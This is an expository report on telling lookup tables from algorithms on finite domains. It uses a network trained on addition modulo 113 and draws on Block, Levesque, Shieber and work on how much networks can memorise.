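# Lookup Tables and Algorithms on Finite Domains: Why Behaviour Cannot Tell Them Apart, and Which Internal Criteria Can

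## Functions, tables and algorithms: the background

A lookup table is a stored list of answers, one for each possible question. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 answers "7 × 8" in this way. Another child may know only how to add, and get 56 by adding seven eights. On the 144 questions the first child has memorised, both children give the same answers, and a listener who hears only the answers cannot tell which child is which. Programmers often replace a slow calculation with a table of results worked out in advance, because reading from memory is quicker.

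It is harder to tell whether a system calculates its answers or looks them up when nobody wrote its procedure down. Neural networks are the usual example, because training adjusts a large set of numbers in the network until its answers come out right. Those answers are easy to check, but checking them doesn't show how the network gets them. Well before trained networks existed, logicians and computer scientists had encountered this gap between what a procedure returns and how it works.

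### Functions as pairs and functions as rules

In modern mathematics a function is a set of pairs, each of an input and its output, with exactly one output for every input. These pairs are the function's extension. Two functions with the same pairs are equal, even if their intensions, the methods of getting from input to output, are different. According to the textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed this definition in 1829, and until 1870 mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful.

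The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) illustrates the difference with two rules. One adds 1 to a number, and the other adds 2 and then subtracts 1. As sets of pairs they are the same function, but as rules they differ because the second takes an extra step. In the lambda calculus, a notation in which logicians treat functions as rules, one cannot prove the two equal without adding a law for that purpose.

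This report uses "extensional" and "intensional" as logicians do. Two systems are extensionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input, whatever happens inside them, and an intensional criterion is a test of how a system produces its output. Philosophers of language use the words differently. For them, two descriptions are extensionally equivalent if they pick out the same thing in the actual world, and intensionally equivalent if they do so in every possible world. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" are extensionally but not intensionally equivalent, because both pick out Everest but would pick out different mountains if a peak outside the Himalayas were taller. The two rules for adding 1 are also intensionally equivalent in this sense, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world.

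### Addition modulo 113

A finite domain is a set of possible inputs that someone could list completely. The running example is addition modulo 113, which adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 20 and 30 give 50, while 100 and 50 add up to 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. Each of the two numbers can take 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

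Two different machines could do the task. The first contains a sheet with 113 rows and 113 columns, with an answer written in each of the 12,769 cells. Given 100 and 50, it goes to row 100, column 50, and returns the number there, 37. The second machine adds the two numbers and, if the total is 113 or more, subtracts 113. One subtraction is always enough, since the largest possible total is 224. A wrong entry in the first machine's sheet would spoil one answer, whereas a fault in the second machine's adder would probably spoil answers all over the grid.

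The first machine is a lookup table in the strict sense, a procedure that stores the answer for each input separately and returns the stored answer. Such a table is possible only because the domain is finite. If the two numbers could be of any size, no finite table could hold all the sums, so a machine that got every sum right could not be a lookup table.

### A provisional definition of an algorithm

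The second machine is an algorithm in the sense that it gets its answers through operations shared across many inputs, rather than by looking up a separate stored answer for each input. This is a working definition, which we test in later sections.

This definition is not always easy to apply, even to ordinary programs. A common way to count the ones in a 32-digit binary number is to cut it into four pieces of eight digits, look up each piece in a table of 256 stored counts, and add the four results. This program contains a table, but it counts as an algorithm because each stored count is used for millions of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. The sheet with 12,769 answers can also involve a shared operation. If the answers are stored in one long row in a computer's memory, the machine finds the right one for every input by multiplying the first number by 113 and adding the second.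 The sheet is still a table, because this calculation only finds the place, and the answer stored there is used for only one input. Many programs could fall between these two, and the definition does not specify how much sharing makes a program an algorithm.

There is probably no sharper line that everybody would accept. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a formal definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, as opposed to just computing the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise definition can do this. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. The modern textbook version divides and keeps the remainder, which does in one step what took Euclid several. Most mathematicians call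 both the Euclidean algorithm. But the subtracting version is slower and suits a simpler processor (such as a child who can subtract but not yet divide), so someone who has to run it may well count two algorithms. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich hold that whether two algorithms are the same depends on who is judging and, more importantly, on the purpose.

Another of their examples compares two programs that work on a tree with a yes-or-no value at each of its 63 branching points and an answer at each of its 64 tips. The first program starts at the root, goes left or right according to the value at each branching point it reaches, and arrives at an answer after reading six values. The second reads all 63 values and then looks up the path in a table with an entry for each of the 2^63 possible combinations. These look like different algorithms, but there are programs in between that read the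 first k values, use a table of size 2^k to get as far down the tree as those values allow, and walk the rest of the way one value at a time. With k = 1 this is the first program, and with k = 63 it is the second. Between any k and k + 1, Blass and colleagues see only what looks like a minor difference in bookkeeping.

This is a good argument against an exact boundary but a much weaker one against the distinction itself. We can tell a heap from a single grain without knowing which added grain makes a heap. The two ends of this chain differ by a table with about nine quintillion entries.

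Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, drops the requirement that each program express exactly one algorithm. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows stand for operations. A program implements the algorithm if it can be built by replacing each arrow with a smaller program. Any program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm therefore also implements the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to compute a remainder. The reverse does not hold, because a program can compute remainders in other ways. A program can thus implement many algorithms at once, some more detailed than others.

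Seiller points out that neural networks are a problem for this account. The complete list of a network's parameters already specifies what it computes, so every network would trivially implement an algorithm. He therefore counts a description as informative only if it is much smaller than the program. Formally, a program of size n must have an algorithm of size at most f(n), where f grows more slowly than n. A standard counting argument then shows that the share of programs with such a description tends to zero as n grows. However, he leaves the choice of f open, and for a single network of fixed size, that choice may determine whether the network counts as implementing an algorithm.

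### A network that adds

Researchers have most closely studied a third machine, a small neural network trained on addition modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and analysed its internal workings in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Following their work requires only a few terms.

The network receives each number as a one-hot input, a list of 113 places with a 1 in the place for that number and a 0 in all the others. The input therefore does not show that 37 is one more than 36. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations are the values the network computes for a particular input. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer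 is a bank of neurons working in parallel, 512 of them in this network. Attention moves information between positions in the input, here from the two numbers to the position where the network gives its answer, in proportions that depend on the input. A network that combines attention with an MLP layer once is a one-layer transformer. It gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

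Researchers study small arithmetic tasks like this one because they can test the network on every input rather than a sample, and because the network is small enough for them to analyse its weights fully.

In this case the analysis turned up a procedure that few people would have written by hand. The network adds by rotation. Think of a dial with a single hand. For a chosen whole number k, the network turns the input a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It does the same with b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two by the school identity

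cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its companion for the sine. The remainder takes care of itself, because 113 steps bring the hand round to where it started, so that 150 steps and 37 steps leave it in the same position. Finally, for every candidate answer c, the last weights turn the hand back by c steps and compute cos(w(a + b − c)). The right c, as the survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it, "will undo the rotation", and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

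With a single value of k, the highest-scoring wrong answer would get about 0.9985, against 1 for the right answer, and a little noise could close that gap. The network instead uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their cosines, which all peak together only at the right answer.

The evidence for this reading is fairly strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, removing part of a network to see which outputs change. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a replication on the same 113 numbers.

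*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. So the set of input-output pairs does not determine the procedure, even among networks trained on examples of the same task.

### When training has covered every input

The network's answers on pairs left out of training were a sign that it was more than a table, even before anyone looked at its weights. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. A table filled in from the training pairs has no answers for the remaining 8,940 or so. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) use the same modulus and split in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, and build an artificial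 memorizer of this kind, with the correct answer on every training pair and zeros everywhere else.

For a long time the 2023 network looked much like that. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, while its accuracy on the others stayed low. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in accuracy. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation mechanism alongside the memorised part, and finally lost the memorised part under weight decay, a training rule that keeps pushing weights towards zero. Accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped only in that last phase. So for a while the network held something like a table and something like an algorithm at once, and the table-like part interfered with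 the algorithm-like part.

Now suppose the training set had contained all 12,769 pairs. This would be exhaustive coverage, meaning that training or testing has reached every input in the domain. The network would answer every pair correctly whether it computed the answers by rotating dials or had stored them one by one, and no unseen pair would remain to test whether it generalizes.

Between them, training and testing in the 2023 experiment also covered every possible pair. The test was still informative because the researchers knew which pairs the network had trained on, which cannot be determined from its answers. Someone who received the finished network without that record would see 12,769 correct answers, the same ones that a table filled in completely beforehand would give. No further test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the network from the table, as the next section proves.

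## Why no input-output test can separate a table from an algorithm

Any program that works on a finite domain can be converted into a lookup table, and any lookup table into a neural network, without changing any outputs. So a test based only on inputs and outputs cannot determine whether a system is a table.

### From a program to a table

If a program halts and returns an output for every input in a finite domain, running it on each input and recording the results produces a lookup table that gives the same answers, including any mistakes. The table can always be completed because there are finitely many runs and each one ends. Addition modulo 113, for example, needs 12,769 runs. This works however long or slow the program is, and whether or not anybody understands it.

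A program that makes random choices may give different answers to the same question, so its table has to store the probability of each answer and sample from those probabilities. If a program remembers earlier questions, its table needs an entry for every possible sequence of questions. The number of sequences is finite as long as their length has a limit.

The network described earlier gives each of the 113 possible answers a logit. A table can store all 113 logits for each pair of inputs, 1,442,897 numbers in total, and so match the network's confidence exactly on every question. Being surer of some sums than others is therefore not evidence that a network calculates its answers rather than looking them up.

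### From a table to a network

Neural networks are no exception. Even a very simple network can be a lookup table, although it contains only weights and neurons and no explicit list of answers.

Let x_a be the place for the number a in the first one-hot input, so that x_a is 1 if the first number is a and 0 otherwise. Let y_b be the same for the second number. Now give the network one neuron for each pair (a, b), and let that neuron compute

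ReLU(x_a + y_b − 1).

For the neuron that belongs to the pair (100, 50), there are only four kinds of input, and in the last of them ReLU turns a negative sum into 0:

| Input | x_100 + y_50 − 1 | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 (both match) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 51 (only the first matches) | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 99 and 50 (only the second matches) | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 99 and 51 (neither matches) | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

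The neuron therefore fires for exactly one of the 12,769 pairs, and each pair makes exactly one neuron in the layer fire. A weight of 1 from this neuron to the answer 37 stores the entry "100 and 50 give 37". When the input is 100 and 50, the answer 37 gets a logit of 1 and the other 112 answers get 0.

The network needs 12,769 neurons, against 512 in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained. Each neuron has two non-zero weights coming in and one going out, which makes 38,307 non-zero weights, plus the −1 that every neuron adds. A standard layout has a place for every possible connection, about 4.3 million here, so more than 99% of the weights are zero. The construction doesn't use the fact that the answers are sums, so replacing all 12,769 answers with random numbers would not change the number of neurons or weights.

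A lookup-table network can also copy a trained network's logits if each neuron has 113 outgoing weights instead of one, set to the logits that the trained network produces for that neuron's input pair. For any input pair, only the matching neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the lookup-table network's logits are exactly those 113 weights.

### What a tester sees

No test based only on a system's answers can distinguish the trained network from the table that copies its logits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The first question is the same for both systems, because the tester has seen no answers yet. Both systems give the same answer, so the next question is also the same, and so on until the verdict. Since both systems get the same verdict and only one of them is a table, the verdict is wrong for one of them. If the tester chooses questions at random, each verdict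 has the same probability for both systems, so the test still can't tell them apart.

A tester could feed both networks an input outside the domain, such as a list with 0.5 in the place for 3 and 0.5 in the place for 5. The networks would probably respond differently, and that would be a real difference in behaviour, but the tester would have changed the domain. The new domain is also finite, because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. If each of the 226 input places holds a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^7232 possible inputs, or about 10^2177. A larger table would match the trained network on all of them. Nobody could build that table, but the proof shows only that such a table exists, not that it can be built.

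### Running time

A function's input-output pairs don't include the time a system takes to produce each output. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Psychologists often use response times as evidence for strong equivalence. If a child takes longer over 9 × 8 than over 9 × 2, she may be adding nines. The evidence is rarely conclusive, since adults who know their tables by heart are also a bit slower on the larger products.

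However, a table can also store response times. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a program that imitates someone's aunt in a typed conversation. Asked for 347 + 702 and then for 40803 divided by 203, the real aunt would probably take longer over the division, so a program that answered both at the same speed could be detected. McDermott therefore stores a delay in milliseconds for each character of each answer, and the program waits that long before typing the character. Timing is then part of the output, so the proof applies again. This works only if the program can find each entry at least as fast as the aunt can think. Recording the timing of the judge's typing as well would enlarge the table enormously, because the same sentence typed at different speeds would need separate entries. McDermott avoids this by assuming that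 each message arrives all at once.

Response times are little help in telling a table from an algorithm in small arithmetic networks. A standard network does the same number of multiplications for every input, so it takes about as long to compute 0 + 0 as 100 + 50.

### A table that holds a conversation

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) applies the idea of a complete table to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour-long test. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all the strings in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with it and types the next sentence in that string. After the judge replies, the machine picks a string that begins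 with all three sentences, and so on. In a leaner version, the programmers store a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

The argument works without the team of programmers. Pruss (2024) assumes only that there is a fact about what a particular person, Alice, would answer at each point in any conversation. A machine containing all those answers is then possible, even if nobody knows what they are. He adds that we obviously couldn't build it.

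One response is to drop the time limit, since no finite list covers conversations of every length. Block points out that people also have a limit, because they die, and few could get through a ninety-year test. One could reply that this is an accident of biology, and that a person's ability to speak would let them continue forever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored. Block accepts that this may be true. But stating it requires separating the part of a person that handles language from the parts that remember and get bored, which already describes how the person works inside. Similarly, we need to know how a pocket calculator adds before we can say that it could add numbers of any length if it had a longer display and more memory.

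An infinite domain therefore rules out tables in theory, but this is little help to a tester, because every tester stops after finitely many sums and a table of just those sums would also pass. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about any black box tested finitely many times.

### Tables too large to build

Block anticipated the objection that his table would be too big. He supposes there are about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred. This gives 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott gets a much larger number by letting the judge type up to 85 words at a time, most of them from a list of 10,000 common ones. A single turn then has more than 10^367 possibilities, and his estimate for the whole tree has more than seventeen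 thousand digits. Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. This may be enough for a claim about what "intelligence" means, but not for someone who wants to know how an actual machine works.

The size argument is clearer for arithmetic, because nobody disputes the right answers. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with an instruction book. The person receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. One possible book, which Levesque calls Book A, has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The person follows the list to a single entry and copies out the sum printed there.

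Levesque thinks it uncontroversial that this person isn't adding. But Book A has (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, as Levesque assumes (the usual estimate is nearer 10^80), each atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. A shorter book could hold only some of the answers. With 10^20 entries, which Levesque puts at about the limit of what anyone could store, the chance that it contains a randomly chosen list is 1 in 10^180, so one random question would almost certainly expose it unless the person correctly guessed a twelve-digit number.

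Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits and four procedures, none of which assumes that the reader knows what a number is. The simplest procedure looks up two digits in the table. The next adds one digit to a three-digit number by three lookups. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, looks up 1 and 5 to get 06, writes down the 6 and carries the 0, then looks up 0 and 1 to get 01. The result is 165. Another procedure does this down a column of twenty digits, and the last works through ten columns from right to left, carrying between them. The whole sum takes 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 lookups in a table with 100 entries. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has really learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

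Levesque also considers Book C, which is somewhere between the two. The person has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 sums in all, and uses it repeatedly to work through the list. Levesque counts this as adding too, because it is ordinary column addition in which each "digit" can take ten billion values instead of ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the person consulted the device once, he would say that they weren't adding. So for him, whether someone is adding doesn't depend on the size of the table alone. He thinks we credit someone with knowing how to add when we can see how their method would extend to longer lists and longer numbers, as Book B's does with perhaps one extra page.

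From this he concludes that nobody could get the twenty-number sums right without adding. Once a complete table is impossible, he says, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. This is plausible, but he doesn't prove it, and the network that adds modulo 113 by rotation is a reason to be less sure what the alternatives are, since it turns each number into angles and never handles digits. Levesque would probably reply that this is also addition, since he allows for procedures that are roundabout or even bizarre. But then "addition" covers nearly every method that isn't a table, and we learn much less from his conclusion about what the person is doing.

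Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, calculates how long a conversation a table could hold if only the laws of physics limited it. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which gives about 17 bits a second. Every extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. He allows storage at one bit per Planck volume (a cube with sides of around 10^-35 metres), a gross overestimate of what matter can hold. A store 13.8 billion light years across could then support a test of 36.6 seconds. Making the store ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds.

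Such a store would be useless in practice, since a signal would take billions of years to reach most of its entries. If a signal has to get to the entry and back in time, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds. At a more reasonable density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius could hold enough entries for 5.6 seconds of conversation. These figures depend only slightly on the assumed rate of speech, because the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Halving the information per word would only double the times.

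The storage limit in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* is the length of the program in the black box. A table needs an entry for every input tested, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. So if the box answers correctly on more inputs than a table of its length could hold, it isn't a table. The post calculates the length of the shortest possible table by giving common entries short codes and rare ones long codes. The best code for an entry that appears n times among M cells is log2(M/n) bits long. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a table of N pairs has 2N cells and takes at least 2N × log2(2N) bits. For a program 10,000 bits long, 502 correct answers would be enough to rule out a table.

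The weak point here is the definition of a table, which requires a stored copy of each input next to its output. The sheet for addition modulo 113 stores no inputs, because the row and column identify them. By the post's formula, a table for this task needs about 287,000 bits, but the sheet needs only 7 bits for each answer, or about 89,000. A 150,000-bit program that got every sum right would therefore not count as a table, even though it could simply be the sheet. The argument still works if we count only the bits for the answers, but the threshold is then lower, and we have to specify which kind of table we are excluding.

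Levesque, Shieber and the LessWrong post all reach a conclusion about how a system works, and the proof shows that they could not have reached it from behaviour alone. Each adds a premise about the system's internal storage. For the sum of twenty numbers or an hour-long conversation, this premise is easy to justify without inspecting the system, because no object in the universe could hold the table. We still need to know that the system gets no outside help. Levesque has to forbid the person in the room to phone a friend, because no sequence of correct sums would reveal the call. For a program of known length, the premise is about that particular program, and someone must have measured it. For addition modulo 113, physical limits do not rule out a table, since the complete table would take up only a small part of any phone's memory.

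### Whether the difference matters

Block designed his machine as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone types. The machine meets the definition, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, and he calls this view psychologism. The idea was about twenty-five years old by then. According to McDermott, John McCarthy mentioned the table argument in passing in 1956, and that year McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking "must involve something relating to the manner in which the machine arrives" at its responses.

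Many philosophers have thought otherwise. Gilbert Ryle held that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about someone's capacities and habits, not about hidden causes. Michael Dummett wrote that if a Martian or a robot learned to use a language as we do, we could credit it with the same knowledge as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block agrees about the Martians, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds work differently from ours. But he claims only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list of stored conversations, are not enough for intelligence, which leaves room for many kinds that are.

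A critic could say that Block is just giving the word a new meaning. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who watched only one board would think Jones brilliant and would change their mind on learning his method, without changing what they meant by "brilliant".

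McDermott has a better objection. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that we are willing to credit it with mental states. A purely mechanical process of optimisation could turn this program into a giant table, with no team of clever writers involved, and McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with the same states. The first half of the proof above is one such process. Block would presumably not accept McDermott's conclusion, since he says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. He cares about how little the machine does when someone talks to it, and its history doesn't change that. I think Block's side is stronger if the question is what the table does now. The thinking, if there was any, took place when the original program ran on each input. Arithmetic shows this fairly clearly.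 Filling in the sheet for addition modulo 113 requires working out 12,769 sums, but reading an entry off it later requires none.

Block also reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged him to compromise by defining intelligence as sensible behaviour by a system that avoids an exponential explosion of search. This definition excludes the giant table. But Block points out that it puts a condition on internal processing, so accepting it means accepting his view that intelligence depends on more than behaviour. He also doubts that the condition picks out the right systems. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail.

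Most people who ask whether a network calculates or looks up its answers are not interested in whether it thinks, and for them the opposing view is simpler. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that a program that calculates a function is, in practice, just a compact way of storing its table, and asks why anyone should care which of two programs is in use if they agree on every possible input. The post's writer grants that the difference is of little interest in this case, but replies that the case is rare. Most systems that people care about can receive far more inputs than they could store. A table in such a system must give wrong outputs for some inputs, and knowing that it is a table helps to predict this.

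That reply is right about most systems, but it doesn't cover the small tasks on which researchers study networks, where a complete table fits easily. On those tasks the two machines always give the same answers, and they differ only when someone does more than query them, such as by modifying or damaging them. Switching from addition modulo 113 to modulo 127 means changing one number in a machine that adds and subtracts, but a machine that looks up answers needs a new table of 16,129 entries. The two machines also respond differently to damage. These differences don't matter to someone who only ever wants sums modulo 113 from a machine that never breaks, and for that person the commenter is correct.

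The same dispute has returned with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. One sceptical view holds that they only match statistical patterns in their training text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe this as treating the models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. They reject the view based on research into what happens inside the models, not on the quality of the models' answers, because a system trained to predict the next word could do so in many different ways. They find that some mechanisms recall fragments of the training text, while others connect many facts through one compact process.

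The commenter under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* also makes a narrower claim that is harder to dispute. Almost all real programs are part table and part algorithm, and for predicting a program's behaviour, knowing which algorithm it contains usually matters more than knowing that it isn't a table. The network that rotates and the machine that adds and subtracts 113 each reuse their own operations across all inputs, but they fail in different ways. The machine still gets every sum below 113 right if it skips its subtraction, whereas the network does no better than chance without its five frequencies.

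## Size: comparing the network with the table it could store

Shieber's argument about storage also works on a smaller scale, for a network of known size. If a network answers every question in its domain correctly but has too little room to store the answers separately, it must exploit some structure in the function. To apply this criterion, we have to compare the network's size with the table's. The table's size is easy to calculate, but there are several ways to measure the network's.

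### The size of the table

Specifying one answer out of 113 takes log2(113) ≈ 6.82 bits, so the whole table for addition modulo 113 takes 12,769 × 6.82 ≈ 87,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. This is slightly less than the 89,000 bits of the sheet described earlier, which uses seven bits for each answer.

A store must be about this size to be able to hold every possible set of answers. There are 113^12,769 ways to fill in the grid, or about 2^87,087. At most 2^B systems can be described in B bits, and each fills in the grid in one way. If B is 100 less than 87,087, these systems together can produce at most one in 2^100 of the possible grids, or roughly one in 10^30.

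Claude Shannon used the same kind of count for electrical circuits in 1949. He showed, as Choi (2026) summarises in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, that almost all functions with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output need circuits of about 2^n/n gates. With 20 inputs, that is more than 52,000 gates. By a similar count, a circuit for a randomly filled 113 × 113 grid would need several thousand gates, whereas a circuit that adds two seven-bit numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary needs about a hundred.

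The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For nearly every way of filling in the grid, this length is close to 87,000 bits. The grid of sums is a rare exception, because a program of one or two lines can print it.

There is no general method for finding the shortest program. Finding a short program for a grid shows that the grid has structure, but failing to find one shows very little. For example, the first 12,769 digits of π in base 113 would look like random answers, although a short program prints them.

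A system smaller than 87,000 bits that gets every sum right must therefore use some regularity in the sums, but possibly not much. Since a + b = b + a, a machine can put the smaller number first and look up the answer in half a table, which stores 6,441 answers in about 44,000 bits. Hardly anyone would say that this machine adds. The evidence that a system does more than look up answers gets stronger as the system gets smaller. A system of 1,000 bits would give about 13 correct answers for every bit.

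Seiller's requirement that an algorithm be much smaller than the program rests on the same counting argument. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long and a description may have at most √1000 ≈ 31 bits. There are fewer than 2^32 descriptions and 2^1000 programs, so if each description leads to one program, almost no program has a description that short. Seiller correctly concludes that we should not expect a neural network with arbitrary weights to have a succinct algorithm. But training doesn't pick weights arbitrarily, so we can infer little from this about how often trained networks have one.

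The words "if each description leads to one program" also matter. When Seiller connects succinctness to Kolmogorov complexity, he assumes a fixed procedure that turns the algorithm back into the program, but his definition of a succinct algorithm does not include one. Without it, a diagram with a single arrow labelled "add modulo 113" would be a very short algorithm for every program that gets the sums right, including the sheet with 12,769 answers. So a short description separates the sheet from an adding machine only if we fix in advance which operations the description may use.

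### The size of the usual network

The one-layer transformer that researchers usually train on this task has about 226,000 weights. The version that Janati and colleagues describe represents each number as a list of 128 values. It has four attention heads (copies of the attention step that run in parallel) and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The MLP layer contains about 131,000 of the weights, attention 66,000, and the parts that read in the numbers and write out the logits 29,000.

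If each weight is a 32-bit number, the network takes up 7.2 million bits, 83 times as much as the table. Even at one bit per weight, it could hold the table two and a half times over. Yet networks like this one compute sums by rotation. So size can rule out a table if the network is too small to hold one, but a large network does not necessarily contain a table. Adding a million useless weights to any adding machine would also make it larger without changing how it adds.

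### Why counting weights misleads

Even in this one direction, the criterion requires knowing how much a network of a given size can store. The lookup-table network from the previous section needs proportionally more weights to store more answers, and it is natural to assume that other networks do too.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network can store arbitrary answers for N inputs with roughly √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the inputs are not too close together. Their construction packs many answers into each weight.

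For addition modulo 113, the network would first turn each pair (a, b) into a single number, for example 2 × (113a + b), so that any two pairs are at least 2 apart. The designer sorts the 12,769 pairs by this number and splits them into about 412 groups of 31. For each group, the designer writes the 31 answers one after another in binary, seven bits each, to form one 217-bit number, and combines the 31 inputs into a second long number in the same way. Both numbers are stored in the weights. When an input arrives, the network selects the two long numbers for its group, reads the stored inputs one at a time until it finds a match, and returns the answer at the same position in the other number.

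This network is a lookup table stored in very long numbers. The answers alone take 417 × 217 ≈ 90,000 bits, so using fewer weights hasn't reduced the number of bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. A network with W weights of B bits each can be described in about W × (B + 2 log2 W) bits by giving the value of each weight and the two neurons it connects. The counting argument applies to that total. A network that stores N answers with N^(1−ε) weights, for some ε between 0 and 1/2, therefore needs around N^ε bits per weight.

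The saving also concerns how the network's size grows with the domain, and it might not appear at all for a domain this small. The construction uses layers of 12 neurons, so there can be up to 144 weights between one layer and the next, or tens of thousands across several hundred layers.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) extends the construction to networks of different shapes. If W now stands for the number of neurons in a layer and L for the number of layers, a network can store N answers when W² × L² is about N, again ignoring logarithms. Such a network has about W² × L weights, which is N/L, so doubling the depth roughly halves the number of weights needed, down to the limit of √N. By this rule, a single layer 113 neurons wide and a very narrow network about 113 layers deep could both store the 12,769 answers,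 but the deep one would need far fewer weights. The saving depends on the inputs being reasonably far apart. If some are extremely close together, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to N.

Whether a table would fit therefore depends on the network's total number of bits, not its number of weights. With 32-bit weights, this is a very weak test. About 2,700 weights could hold all 87,000 bits, so only a network smaller than that is certain not to contain the table.

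### How much trained networks store

Few researchers expect training to find weights in which every bit stores part of an answer, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could. Researchers have therefore measured how much networks store in practice.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. With more data, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (any number that training adjusts, usually a weight). According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports 2 bits per parameter, as a lower bound, for a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished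 language model.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how much small transformers of the kind that learn modular arithmetic can memorize. Song and Ye gave the networks random answers to learn and counted how many bits each network saved compared with guessing. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 1 saves all the bits of that answer, and one that spreads its guesses evenly saves none. The largest total grew by about 0.785 bits for each extra parameter.

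These rates lead to very different estimates of how many parameters a network needs to hold the 87,000-bit table:

| Rate of storage | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 32-bit weight | 32 | 2,700 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 24,000 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | at least 2 | at most 44,000 |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 111,000 |

The usual network, with 226,000 weights, is big enough by all of them.

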